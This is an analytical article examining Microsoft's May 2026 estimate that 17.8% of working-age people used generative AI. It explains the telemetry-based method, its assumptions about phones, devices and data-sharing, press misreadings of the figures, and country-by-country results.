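# Microsoft's estimate that 17.8% of working-age people used generative AI in early 2026

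## What Microsoft reported in May 2026

The Global AI Diffusion Report is Microsoft's recurring estimate of how many people use generative AI, both worldwide and in individual economies. Generative AI is software, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, that produces text, images, computer code or other material on request. Microsoft published the first edition in November 2025. In the May 2026 edition, *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), Microsoft estimated that 17.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI product in the first quarter of the year, up from 16.3%. Juan Lavista Ferres, Microsoft's chief data scientist, announced the findings on 7 May in a Microsoft blog post, *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026).

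Microsoft calls this percentage the AI user share. It is the share of the working-age population, meaning everyone aged 15 to 64 with or without a job, who used a generative AI product "during the reported period". Microsoft bases the estimate on telemetry, the usage data that software sends back to its maker, rather than on a survey. It then adjusts the estimate for each country's devices, internet access and population.

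The share of working-age people using generative AI rose from 24.7% to 27.5% in the Global North, Microsoft's group of mostly richer economies. In the Global South, which includes most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia, it rose from 14.1% to 15.4%, less than half as many percentage points. The world figure of 17.8% is much closer to the South's because about four in five of the world's 15-to-64-year-olds live there, judging from these percentages.

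The United Arab Emirates came first at 70.1%, followed by Singapore at 63.4% and Norway, almost fifteen points behind Singapore. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, moved up from 24th to 21st with 31.3%. Twenty-six economies exceeded 30%, up from 18 in the previous edition. The change was smaller than that count suggests, because all eight newcomers, including Germany and the United States, had already been between 27.8% and 29.8% and passed 30% with fairly ordinary gains of 2.3 to 3.4 points. Microsoft also reported that developers were uploading much more code, and cautiously argued that AI coding tools may be raising demand for developers.

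### The worldwide series

Microsoft has published four worldwide figures. In January, Microsoft (2026) reported that the share rose from 15.1% in the first half of 2025 to 16.3% in the second half. The May edition repeated both numbers and added the 17.8% for the first quarter of 2026. On 21 September 2026 Microsoft released its second-quarter estimate, 18.8%. That last figure comes from press accounts, including a report on the new edition by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) and *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. Both give the same figures for the world, the North (28.8%) and the South (16.2%), but for the United Arab Emirates RYT9 gives 73.3% and IT之家 gives 70.1%. The 70.1% is the first-quarter figure, so IT之家 probably carried it over by mistake.

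The table gives both percentage-point growth, which is the new share minus the old one, and relative growth, which is that difference divided by the old share. It also gives an approximate number of people.

| Period, as labelled by Microsoft | AI user share | Growth in percentage points | Relative growth | Approximate number of users aged 15 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | – | – | 800 million |
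| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 1.2 | 7.9% | 860 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 1.5 | 9.2% | 940 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 1.0 | 5.6% | just under 1 billion |

Microsoft gave no head count in May. Applying 17.8% to a working-age population of roughly 5.3 billion, about 65% of everyone alive, gives about 940 million users. If the population figure were off by 100 million, that estimate would change by about 18 million. The rise from 16.3% to 17.8% corresponds to some 80 million additional users.

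Microsoft has published larger head counts elsewhere. In November 2025, *Understanding global AI diffusion* reported that more than 1.2 billion people had used AI tools in under three years, and Microsoft later raised this to 1.3 billion. Read literally, these are cumulative totals, which would include people who tried a chatbot in 2023 and never used one again. But 15.1% and 16.3% of the entire world population also come to about 1.2 and 1.3 billion. This close match suggests that Microsoft multiplied a working-age percentage by the population of all ages. Its wording in January was similarly loose. It defined the measure as a share of "people worldwide", with no age range, while the accompanying post, *Global AI adoption in 2025*, described the northern figure as a share of the working-age population. Under the definition Microsoft gave in May, 17.8% corresponds to 940 million people.

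### The institute and Microsoft's interest in the answer

The report comes from Microsoft's AI Economy Institute. The company's web page *AI Economy Institute* calls it Microsoft's "flagship think tank" and says it studies how AI affects work, education and productivity. Lavista Ferres heads the institute, according to Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026). Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, has discussed the findings with Lavista Ferres on a company podcast. The institute also has outside senior fellows, including economists at Stanford, New York University and the World Bank.

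The data come from another Microsoft group, the AI for Good Lab, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. Lavista Ferres, who wrote the technical paper on the method with four others, links the two efforts.

Microsoft earns money when people use AI, and increasingly in proportion to how much they use it. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that the number of Copilot customers actively consuming credits under usage-based billing grew by more than 75% in the quarter to the end of September 2026. *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that the company signed data centre leases worth $130 billion, while revenue in its intelligent cloud segment rose 32% to $39.3 billion. The leases commit Microsoft to spending that depends on future demand, and evidence that AI use is spreading quickly helps to justify it.

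Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the top-ranked country, the United Arab Emirates, where it is investing $15.2 billion. In a press release about the ranking, Microsoft linked the result to its own training programmes there and projected that it and its partners would contribute $74.4 billion to the Emirati economy.

None of this makes the estimate wrong. It ranks the United States, Microsoft's home market, only 21st, which suggests the company wasn't just looking for a flattering number. Microsoft has published its method and a dataset of country figures, but not the raw telemetry. Outsiders can therefore check the arithmetic and compare the results with other sources, but they can't reproduce the estimate from the original data.

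### When the rise took place

Microsoft's publications don't make clear how long the share took to rise from 16.3% to 17.8%. The summary of the May edition places the rise "during the quarter", which would mean between the start of January and the end of March. The tables in the same document label the starting figure "H2 2025" (July to December), while a Microsoft release for Switzerland labels it "Q4 2025". Microsoft's post *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* counts the US gain of three points "from the end of 2025". The end point is not quite fixed either, since the tables assign the new figures to the first quarter and the world map showing them is dated March 2026.

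Outside readers have interpreted the comparison period differently. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) treats the 2025 figure as use at any time in the second half of that year, and The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) also compares the first quarter of 2026 with the second half of 2025. Hwang, writing for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, took the comparison to be with "the previous quarter".

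The labels matter because a longer period can include more occasional users. Someone who tried a chatbot only once, in August 2025, would be counted in a window from July to December but not in one from October to December. If the 16.3% covers a full half-year and the 17.8% covers only a quarter, comparing them would understate the growth.

Two details in the May edition suggest that the figures cover shorter periods. A chart of the AI user share over time, for the world and for Japan, plots three-month averages. The text on the fastest-growing economies also describes growth "since June 2025", although the chart beside it compares the first quarter of 2026 with the first half of 2025, so Microsoft evidently treats the half-year figure as a June figure. The most plausible reading is that each published number is an average over the three months ending in June 2025, December 2025 or March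 2026. "H2 2025", "Q4 2025" and "the end of 2025" would then all refer to the same period, as would "Q1 2026" and "March 2026". This is still an inference, because Microsoft does not state it explicitly in the May edition.

The monthly pace depends on the dates chosen. For a figure averaged over a period, the calculation below counts from the middle of that period.

| Reading of the two figures | Time between them | Percentage points per month |
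|---|---|---|
| October–December average, then January–March average | 3 months | 0.50 |
| July–December average, then January–March average | 4.5 months | 0.33 |
| July–December average, then March alone | 5.5 months | 0.27 |

If "during the quarter" literally means from the end of December to the end of March, the pace is also 0.50 points a month. Microsoft publishes the shares to one decimal place, so the actual rise could be anywhere from 1.4 to 1.6 points, which changes the monthly pace by about 0.03 points at most.

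The previous increase, from 15.1% to 16.3%, took about six months on any of these readings, or 0.20 points a month. So growth sped up in early 2026, as Microsoft concluded, but depending on the reading, the pace may have risen by a third or more than doubled. From the first to the second quarter of 2026, the share rose by 1.0 point in three months, or 0.33 points a month. On the first reading, growth surged in the winter and slowed by a third in the spring. On the second, it held steady through the first half of 2026, and on the third, it was still speeding up. With only four data points and uncertain dates, the latest change is weak evidence of a trend.

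### Two common misreadings

Some coverage confused percentage points with per cent. CoinGeek reported that AI use had risen "by 1.5%", from 16.3% to 17.8%, but a 1.5% rise would have taken the share only to about 16.5%. The relative growth was 9.2%. IT-Online made the same mistake for South Africa, which ranked 46th of the 147 economies. It called the rise from 21.1% to 23.1% an increase of 2%, when the relative increase was 9.5%. IT之家 reported growth of 1% in its headline about the second quarter, when the relative growth was 5.6%.

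The other error is to describe people who used AI at some point in the period as workers who use it every day. Enterprise DNA's *1 in 6 Workers Use AI Daily, but the Adoption Gap Widens* makes both mistakes in its title. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), on the September edition, also describes the measure as the number of people who use AI daily, and Middle East AI News' *UAE leads the world in AI adoption with 70% workplace usage* presents the Emirati figure as workplace use. "Working age" is an age bracket that includes 15-year-old students, stay-at-home parents and people who retired at 60, and any of them counts as a user after asking a chatbot for a recipe. Measuring the share of employed people who use AI at work, or of anyone who uses it daily, would require different data. Microsoft's own phrasing encourages some of this confusion. In May it wrote that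 the "intensity of use" had increased in the leading economies, but the figure that had increased was the share of people using AI at all, which doesn't measure how often or for how long anyone uses it.

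## How Windows usage data become a population estimate

Microsoft can't count the world's AI users directly. It can see visits to AI services from Windows computers that send it data, and it has to estimate the rest: visits from Windows computers that send nothing, from Macs and iPads, and from phones. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, described the method in November 2025, and the May 2026 edition still cites their paper for it. They sum up the calculation as a product of three terms:

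AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of population with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

"Desktop" here includes laptops and tablets. The full calculation has more steps, which are easier to follow using an invented country with 10 million people aged 15 to 64.

### Visits to 19 services

The raw material is diagnostic data from Windows PCs and tablets. Microsoft has put the number of devices at over a billion, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). In these logs, Misra and colleagues look for visits to 19 services:

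| Type | Services |
|---|---|
| General assistants from the United States and Europe | ChatGPT, Claude, Google Gemini, Grok, Meta.ai, Microsoft Copilot, Mistral.ai, Perplexity |
| Specialised tools | Character.ai (conversations with invented characters), Khanmigo.ai (tutoring), Midjourney (images) |
| Chinese assistants | DeepSeek, ERNIE Bot, Tongyi Qianwen, Xiaowei |
| Russian assistants | Alice, GigaChat, NanoSemantics AI Assistant |
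| Korean assistant | CLOVA X |

One visit in the period is enough to count someone as an AI user, according to Our World in Data's notes on the data. The paper doesn't define a visit further, so it's unclear whether, for example, accidentally clicking the Copilot button in Windows would count.

The list omits Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance that has more than 100 million daily users according to AIport's *AI Diffusion or AI Visibility*, a blog post critical of the estimate. It also omits Kimi, another Chinese chatbot, and AI features inside other products, such as the Yuanbao assistant in the messaging app WeChat and the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results. Leaving out search answers is defensible, since many people see them without asking for them, but leaving out Doubao is harder to defend and affects other Microsoft figures. In January Microsoft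 gave DeepSeek 89% of the Chinese market. If Doubao is anywhere near as large as AIport reports, that figure can only be a share of the services Microsoft tracks.

Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a newer list. The May edition doesn't include one, and *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names only ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, "and others". Microsoft may have added services without announcing it.

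### The 90-minute filter

Many Windows users barely use the computer that Microsoft observes. They may browse mostly on a phone or another computer, so their AI use wouldn't show up in the logs. Misra and colleagues therefore keep only users with at least 90 minutes of usage in a month, about three minutes a day.

The 90-minute threshold applies to all the activity that Microsoft observes, as Our World in Data notes, and a person who passes it needs only one AI visit to count. AIport misreads it as 90 minutes on AI services, which would make the estimate a count of fairly committed users. Such a minimum would lower the estimate, whereas the actual filter raises it by removing people who show little activity of any kind. Suppose Microsoft observes 100 users, of whom 80 use their computers regularly and 20 hardly ever do. If 24 of the regular users and one of the others visit an AI service,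 the share is 25% without the filter (25 of 100) and 30% with it (24 of 80).

The 90-minute filter is reasonable for describing people who really use their computers. But Misra and colleagues later multiply the result by an estimate of all active devices, and they don't mention filtering those devices the same way. If they don't, they are assuming that rarely used computers have the same rate of AI use as regularly used ones, which raises the final estimate.

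### Blending where few users share data

In some countries, particularly in parts of Europe, most Windows users decline to send diagnostic data. Where a country's opt-in rate is below the global average, Misra and colleagues mix its observed AI use with the average for all countries:

blended use = γ̄ × (ᾱ − α)/ᾱ + γ × α/ᾱ

Here γ is the share of observed users in the country who use AI, γ̄ is the global average of that share, α is the country's opt-in rate and ᾱ is the global average opt-in rate. γ̄ is not the 17.8% figure, because it covers Microsoft users rather than the whole population. Where α is above ᾱ, the adjustment leaves γ unchanged.

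In the invented country, 30% of observed users use AI, the global average is 20%, and the opt-in rate is half the average. Both weights are then one half, so blended use is 20% × 0.5 + 30% × 0.5 = 25%.

Misra and colleagues justify mixing in the global average as a guard against noisy or unrepresentative samples. Noise is unlikely to be a problem at this scale. If only 5% of 10 million Windows users shared their data, Microsoft would still observe 500,000 people, and random sampling error on a share of 30% would be about a tenth of a percentage point. The more serious risk is that people who share data differ from those who don't. For instance, an employer that switches off diagnostic data on its staff's machines removes office workers from the sample, and they probably use AI more than average. Adding the global average doesn't correct for this, because it only replaces part of a possibly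 skewed local figure with one from other countries. There's no particular reason to expect the world average to be close to the true share in, say, a rich country in northern Europe.

AIport objects that blending flattens regional differences and undercounts actual use. Blending does flatten differences, but it lowers the estimate only where observed use is above the average and raises it elsewhere. The paper gives no opt-in rates by country, so outsiders can't tell which estimates blending changes most. Countries just above the average opt-in rate get no adjustment, however many of their users decline to share data. If the average were 60%, a country at 61% would be treated as representative even though 39% of its users were missing from the data.

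### From Windows users to the whole population

The 25% applies to Windows users. To extend it to everyone of working age, Misra and colleagues estimate how many computers and tablets the country has per working-age person. They divide the number of Windows devices active in a month by Windows' share of the PC and tablet market, as measured by the web analytics company StatCounter, and then divide the result by the working-age population. If the invented country has 3 million active Windows devices and Windows has 75% of the market, the country has 4 million devices in total, or 0.4 per person of working age.

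This ratio can exceed 1, because many people in rich countries have several devices. Misra and colleagues therefore convert it into a factor that runs from 0.1 upwards:

F = 0.1 + 0.9 × (R − Rmin)/(R90 − Rmin)

R is the country's device ratio, Rmin is the lowest ratio of any country, and R90 is the 90th percentile, which nine out of ten countries fall below. With R = 0.4, Rmin = 0.02 and R90 = 0.9, the fraction is 0.38/0.88, or 0.432, and F is 0.489. Multiplying F by the blended use of 25% gives a desktop AI share of 12.2%.

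F is an index of how a country's device ratio compares with other countries' ratios, although it is labeled the share of the population with a desktop device in the summary formula. If R90 were 1.2 instead of 0.9, the invented country's F would fall from 0.489 to 0.390, even if its own device ratio stayed the same. The formula as printed also allows F to exceed 1 for countries above the 90th percentile. A country with 1.2 devices per person would have an F of 1.31, so its estimated share of people using AI on a desktop would be higher than the share of its Windows users who use AI. Misra and colleagues probably limit F to 1, since they call the 90th percentile a cap.

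The constant of 0.1 matters most in the poorest countries. The invented country gets a factor about a fifth higher than its actual device ratio, which is tolerable. The country with the lowest ratio, 0.02, gets a factor of 0.1, which is five times too high if one reads it as ownership. Suppose 20% of that country's Windows users use AI and its phones generate four times as much web traffic as its computers. The full method gives an AI user share of 9.8%, while replacing F with the plain device ratio would give 2.0%. About four-fifths of the estimate would come from a constant that Misra and colleagues added by hand. They added it because estimates for countries with few computers could otherwise come out "unrealistically low". They may well be right, since people share computers and many have only a phone. But the method therefore includes a judgement about what a realistic answer looks like,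 and the size of the constant has no source.

This step also makes two smaller assumptions. The calculation gives owners of Macs and iPads the same rate of AI use as Windows users. It also limits the population in the denominator to people aged 15 to 64, but the paper describes no step that removes visits by younger or older people. Misra and colleagues argue that children and older people use PCs less, and they cite a Pew survey from early 2024 in which 6% of Americans aged 65 and over had tried ChatGPT. The error was probably small then and will grow as older people take up AI.

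Microsoft says it adjusts the estimate for internet penetration, but none of the paper's formulas has a term for it. In those formulas, internet access affects the result only indirectly, through the number of active devices and the amount of web traffic. Either the description is imprecise or Microsoft has added a step since the paper came out.

### Adding phone users

Microsoft doesn't observe AI use on phones. Misra and colleagues infer it from StatCounter's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in each country, their mobile scaling factor:

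P = M × D

D is the desktop AI share, M is the mobile scaling factor, and P is the share of people who use AI on a phone. In the invented country, M is 1.5, so P is 1.5 × 12.2%, or 18.3%.

The 12.2% and the 18.3% can't simply be added, because some people use AI on both kinds of device. Misra and colleagues assume that the two habits are statistically independent, meaning that a person who uses AI on a computer is neither more nor less likely than anyone else to use it on a phone. The overlap is then the product of the two shares, and the final estimate is:

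A = D + P − (D × P)

For the invented country, this gives 12.2% + 18.3% − 2.2% = 28.3%, or 2.83 million people. The three-term summary formula gives the same answer only if its last term is about 2.3. If the last term were the traffic ratio of 1.5, the formula would count only the phone users.

More than half of these people, 16.1 of the 28.3 percentage points, use AI only on a phone. Microsoft has not observed any of them using AI. It infers their use from the behaviour of Windows users and the traffic ratio.

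That requires AI use to divide between phones and computers in the same way as web traffic in general. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that this is an assumption and is difficult to validate. It could be wrong in either direction. People write reports and code on computers, so AI use may lean towards the desktop. On the other hand, much phone use takes place in apps, which a measure of web traffic doesn't capture. The ratio is also based on traffic rather than people, so someone who opens ten pages on a phone for every page on a laptop pushes it up, despite being one person on each device. In the invented country, the final estimate would be 20.3% if AI use leaned towards computers strongly enough to make the right ratio 0.75, and 44.4% if the right ratio were 3.

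Where a country's ratio is more than 1.8 times its regional average, Misra and colleagues also replace it with that average. They chose 1.8 because it corresponds to roughly the 90th percentile worldwide. This protects against outliers, but it also lowers the estimate in countries where people really do rely on phones far more than people in neighbouring countries. It also makes the estimate drop suddenly once a country passes the limit. If the regional average is 1.5, a country with a ratio of 2.7, exactly at the limit, keeps its ratio and gets an estimate of 41.2%. At 2.71, the ratio is replaced with 1.5 and the estimate falls to 28.3%. Lowering ratios above the limit only to the limit would have avoided this drop.

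### How much the overlap matters

Independence is the assumption I would expect to fail most clearly, and Misra and colleagues themselves doubt it.

In a footnote, they write that the true overlap is probably larger, because people who use AI on one device tend to use it on another, and that this could cause "a slight overestimation".

"Slight" seems too mild. If desktop and phone use are independent, only 18.3% of the invented country's desktop AI users also use AI on a phone, the same share as in the whole population. If half of the desktop users did, the estimate would fall from 28.3% to 24.4%. If all of them did, it would fall to 18.3%, because they would all already be counted as phone users.

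| Variation on the invented country | AI user share |
|---|---|
| Method as described | 28.3% |
| No blending with the global average | 33.4% |
| Actual device ratio (0.4) in place of the factor (0.489) | 23.5% |
| AI use on phones half as high as web traffic implies | 20.3% |
| Half of desktop AI users also use AI on a phone | 24.4% |
| All desktop AI users also use AI on a phone | 18.3% |

The same arithmetic shows roughly how much the overlap between computer and phone users could affect the worldwide figure. If the mobile ratio were 1.5 worldwide, a share of 17.8% would consist of 7.5% on computers and 11.2% on phones, minus a small overlap. If half the computer users also used AI on phones, the total would be 14.9%, and if all of them did, it would be 11.2%. The real ratios vary by country, so these numbers only indicate the size of the problem. Other errors, such as the missing services,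 make the estimate too low rather than too high.

### Which months the figures cover

Microsoft applies the 90-minute filter and counts devices separately for each month. The published shares are probably three-month averages. If so, they reflect the average number of monthly users rather than everyone who used AI during the quarter, and someone who opened ChatGPT in only one month would count as a third of a user.

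The paper also gives reason to doubt the date of the earliest figure, 15.1%. Misra and colleagues pooled data going back to late 2024 unless they noted otherwise, and their country table contains the same values that Microsoft later labelled "H1 2025". So the 15.1% probably isn't an average for the three months ending in June 2025, even if the later figures are three-month averages. Microsoft's January report put worldwide growth since October 2024 at 35%, which implies a share of about 12% in that month. Because use was rising, an average that reaches back to late 2024 would be lower than the mid-2025 level. The rise in the second half of 2025 would then be smaller than the reported 1.2 points, and the acceleration in early 2026 would be sharper than it appears.

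### The authors' checks

Misra and colleagues compare their results with three kinds of outside evidence. They find that their top five countries, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Norway, Ireland and France, all appear in the top 20 of several AI indices, including the Oxford Government AI Readiness Index. This is a weak test, because a top-20 place is a loose standard and government readiness is different from public use. The two can differ widely. The United States, for example, leads in building AI models and infrastructure but came only 23rd in the paper's own ranking.

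A World Bank ranking of ChatGPT traffic per internet user is a more relevant comparison. Misra and colleagues report general agreement for countries such as Singapore, the United States and Canada, though they give no correlation. The ranking puts Brunei, Suriname, and St Kitts and Nevis at the top, which they attribute to a few heavy users or to unreliable data from tiny populations. That's plausible, but they can't test it with their own data, because their table has no entry for Brunei or for St Kitts and Nevis and gives Suriname a pooled estimate, the same 8.3% as Guyana and Venezuela.

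Misra and colleagues also looked at Google Trends, which measures how often people search for a term relative to other searches. Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama ranked very high for "ChatGPT", which they take as support for their finding that people in many developing countries use AI eagerly once they have internet access. Their country table only partly supports this. Among internet users, AI use is 33% in Pakistan, 26% in Panama and 22% in Nepal, compared with an average of about 20%. It is below average in Peru, at 16%, and in Sri Lanka, which at 12% is close to a counterexample. The link in their reference list leads to a single day of searches for "chatgp", without the final t, though this error may be only in the reference and not in the analysis.

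All three comparisons test the order of countries, not the size of their shares, so a method that doubled every country's share would pass them equally well. Household surveys and company records are a better test of whether the shares are the right size.

### What the method does well

Misra and colleagues make a good case that no comparable measure existed when they wrote. Their estimate covers 147 economies, compared with 36 in Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool and 69 jurisdictions in the OECD's database of AI policies. It includes people without internet access in the denominator, whereas the World Bank's ranking leaves them out. It also counts users, so a few people who use AI all day affect it less than they would affect traffic data.

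The method is also faster than surveys. Misra and colleagues can see a change within weeks, or even days, while most surveys appear once or twice a year. On Windows computers, Microsoft logs actual visits, so the method doesn't depend on people remembering what they used or knowing that it was AI. This advantage doesn't apply to phones, where the method relies on an assumption about web traffic.

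They acknowledge that the data lean towards desktop computers and Microsoft's own customers, and that coverage is thin in Russia, in Iran and partly in China. They suggest adding data from companies that track mobile apps or web traffic, such as Sensor Tower and Similarweb, but the May 2026 edition doesn't mention any such addition. In the county paper, Misra and colleagues repeat that adjusting for phones and internet access can't fully remove the bias from observing only one company's users.

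AIport also raises the problem of VPNs, which route a connection through another country. Many people in Iran, China and Russia need one to reach foreign AI services. If Microsoft locates users by internet address, as it does in its American county estimates, it may count an Iranian who uses ChatGPT through a German server as a user in Germany. That would distort the ranking of countries more than the world total.

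### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

Misra and colleagues argue that scaling up to phones doesn't affect the desktop trend. This is true of relative growth as long as the factors stay fixed. Suppose AI use among Windows users grows by a tenth everywhere, so that blended use in the invented country rises from 25% to 27.5%. The estimate rises from 28.3% to 30.9%, or by 9.1%. If desktop and phone users overlapped completely, it would rise from 18.3% to 20.2%, or by 10%. The gain is 2.6 percentage points in the first case and 1.8 in the second. A fixed error in the device factor or the overlap therefore distorts the level and the percentage-point growth but barely changes relative growth.

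Factors that change over time are more troublesome, because small movements in them can look like growth or decline:

| Change in the invented country | New estimate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| AI use among observed users rises from 30% to 32% | 29.3% | +1.0 |
| The global average rises from 20% to 22%, with no change at home | 29.3% | +1.0 |
| The opt-in rate falls from 50% to 40% of the global average | 27.3% | −1.0 |
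| The mobile ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.6 | 29.4% | +1.1 |

Only the first row describes a real change in how many people in the country use AI. But all four changes are about the same size, and similar to the worldwide rise of 1.5 points that Microsoft reported in May.

Microsoft doesn't say in the paper whether it updates these inputs for each edition, but the published figures suggest that it holds them fixed or averages them over long periods. All 147 shares rose between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and in the previous period only Jamaica's and Ukraine's fell, each by 0.1 points. If Microsoft had used fresh traffic ratios and opt-in rates in every edition, some countries' shares would probably have dropped by a point or so.

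In that case the reported growth is essentially growth in the share of Windows users who visit the listed services, scaled up. That makes the trend more trustworthy than the level, but the estimate doesn't capture changes in how people divide their AI use between devices. Microsoft misses new users who come to AI mainly through phones, and it counts people who already use AI on a phone as new users when they start using it on an office computer. In the invented country, each additional desktop user adds about 2.1 people to the estimate, because the method assumes that phone use has grown in proportion. Employers were rolling out AI tools during this period, so some of the measured growth could come from existing phone users starting to use AI at work.

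Switching between services has a similar effect. Misra and colleagues cite the jump in Chinese use after DeepSeek's release in January 2025 as proof that their measure reacts quickly, and they interpret it as a wave of new AI users. But someone who switched from Doubao to DeepSeek would also have been counted as a new user, and would have disappeared from the data after switching back.

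## What the estimate shows country by country

In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft's estimates ranged from 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates to 5.7% in Cambodia. Egypt ranked in the middle of the 147 economies at 14.8%, and only 61 economies were above the world figure of 17.8%.

The table below covers 16 economies across that range. The first three shares come from Microsoft's May edition, and the figures for GDP per person are those Misra and colleagues used in their technical paper. The second-quarter shares come from press reports by RYT9, IT之家 and the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan (*الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %*, 2026). These reports mostly cover the leading economies, so the lower rows have gaps.

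| Economy | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% | $49,041 |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% | $84,734 |
| Norway | 45.3% | 46.4% | 48.6% | 49.4% | $87,925 |
| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% | $44,691 |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% | $33,121 |
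| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% | $82,769 |
| Denmark | 26.6% | 28.7% | 31.2% | – | $68,454 |
| Japan | 16.7% | 19.1% | 22.5% | 24.7% | $33,767 |
| India | 14.2% | 15.7% | 17.6% | – | $2,481 |
| China | 15.4% | 16.3% | 16.4% | – | $12,614 |
| Iran | 9.6% | 10.7% | 12.6% | – | $4,466 |
| Thailand | 9.1% | 10.7% | 12.4% | 13.4% | $7,182 |
| Nigeria (pooled estimate) | 8.7% | 9.3% | 10.1% | – | $1,597 |
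| Russia | 7.6% | 8.0% | 9.5% | – | $13,817 |
| Kenya | 7.8% | 8.1% | 8.7% | – | $1,952 |
| Cambodia | 4.6% | 5.1% | 5.7% | – | $2,430 |

The ranking leaves out Hong Kong and most places with fewer than 2 million people, including Luxembourg, Iceland and Bahrain, because they aren't on Microsoft's list of economies. Some of them might otherwise rank near the top.

Many of the ranks depend on tiny differences. In May Microsoft wrote that the United States had "finally started to move up", from 24th to 21st. It passed Denmark, Germany and Poland, which had been at most 0.4 points ahead in the previous edition and were now at most 0.3 points behind. The assumption about phone use alone can shift an estimate by several points, so these four countries are effectively tied. In the second quarter the United States stayed 21st, although its share rose by 1.7 points, compared with 1.0 for the world.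 MediaPost wrote in its headline that the country "stalls", presumably because its rank hadn't changed.

South Korea's rise is too large to dismiss this way. It gained almost 15 points and rose from 25th in the first half of 2025 to 12th a year later.

### Income and its exceptions

Richer economies generally have a higher share of AI users. Misra and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.83 between this share and GDP per person, where 1 means the two rankings have the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. That is high for a comparison of countries, but there are large exceptions. Four economies in the paper have a GDP per person of between $33,000 and $34,000, and their shares in the first half of 2025 were 39.7% in Spain, 25.9% in South Korea, 17.7% in Kuwait and 16.7% in Japan. Jordan's share, 25.4%, was close to that of the United States, although its GDP per person is about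 a twentieth of the US figure.

The calculation itself creates part of the 0.83 correlation with income, so the correlation is a less reliable guide to how people actually use AI. Imagine two countries in which 25% of Windows users use AI. The first is rich, has enough computers to get the full device factor, and has 0.8 times as much mobile as desktop traffic. The second is poor, has a device factor of 0.2, and has twice as much mobile as desktop traffic. Microsoft's method would give the rich country a share of 40% and the poor one 14.5%. The rich country's share should be higher, because people without a device can't use AI. But the size of the gap depends on how the method converts computers per person into users, and especially on how it estimates AI use among people who own only a phone.

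Among rich economies, extra income makes less difference to adoption. Misra and colleagues found that adoption in most of them was between 25% and 45%, with the United Arab Emirates and Singapore far higher. In a chart caption, they suggested that the levelling-off might mean "a potential ceiling to AI adoption given current conditions". If there was a ceiling, it has since risen, as Ireland, France and Norway were all just under 50% by the second quarter of 2026, and Spain had passed 45%.

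Misra and colleagues single out the United States and Denmark as falling below the trend for their income. They suggest public sentiment, education, regulation and the use of AI at work as possible reasons, without testing any of them. Denmark is the more puzzling case. It resembles Norway in income, schooling and internet access, yet its share was 18.7 points lower in the first half of 2025. It also sits in a surprisingly uniform group of European countries:

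| Country | GDP per person | Share in the first half of 2025 | Gain in the first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | $15,886 | 25.4% | 2.4 points |
| Poland | $22,057 | 26.4% | 2.5 points |
| Hungary | $22,142 | 27.9% | 2.4 points |
| Czech Republic | $31,591 | 26.0% | 2.3 points |
| Italy | $39,003 | 25.8% | 2.4 points |
| Finland | $52,926 | 25.6% | 2.2 points |
| Germany | $54,343 | 26.5% | 2.5 points |
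| Denmark | $68,454 | 26.6% | 2.5 points |

Denmark's GDP per person is more than four times Bulgaria's, but their shares of people using AI differ by only 1.2 points and their latest gains by 0.1 points. Perhaps people in the two countries do use AI at similar rates. The blending step may also explain the similarity, because adding the same global average to several countries' figures makes them look more alike. But blending can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft then adjusts the figures for computers and phones, and those adjustments differ between Bulgaria and Denmark.

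If blending explains Denmark's low figure, Denmark may not be below the trend. The same doubt applies to the United States only if many American users decline to share data, but the paper mentions this only in Europe.

### Thirty-six economies with six estimates

A quarter of the rows in Microsoft's table contain estimates for groups of neighbouring economies. Misra and colleagues gave an economy its own estimate only if it had at least 2 million inhabitants and enough monthly traffic in Microsoft's data. They combined the other economies' data with their neighbours' and gave every member of a group the same figure.

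| Group | Economies | Share in the first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Angola, Madagascar, Malawi, Mozambique | 4 | 10.9% |
| French Guiana, Guyana, Suriname, Venezuela | 4 | 10.3% |
| Nigeria, Ghana, Niger, Mali, Benin, Burkina Faso, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Mauritania, Sierra Leone, Togo | 12 | 10.1% |
| Cameroon, Central African Republic, Chad, Congo, Democratic Republic of the Congo | 5 | 8.7% |
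| Ethiopia, Tanzania, Uganda, Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, Burundi, Eritrea | 8 | 7.6% |
| Afghanistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan | 3 | 6.1% |

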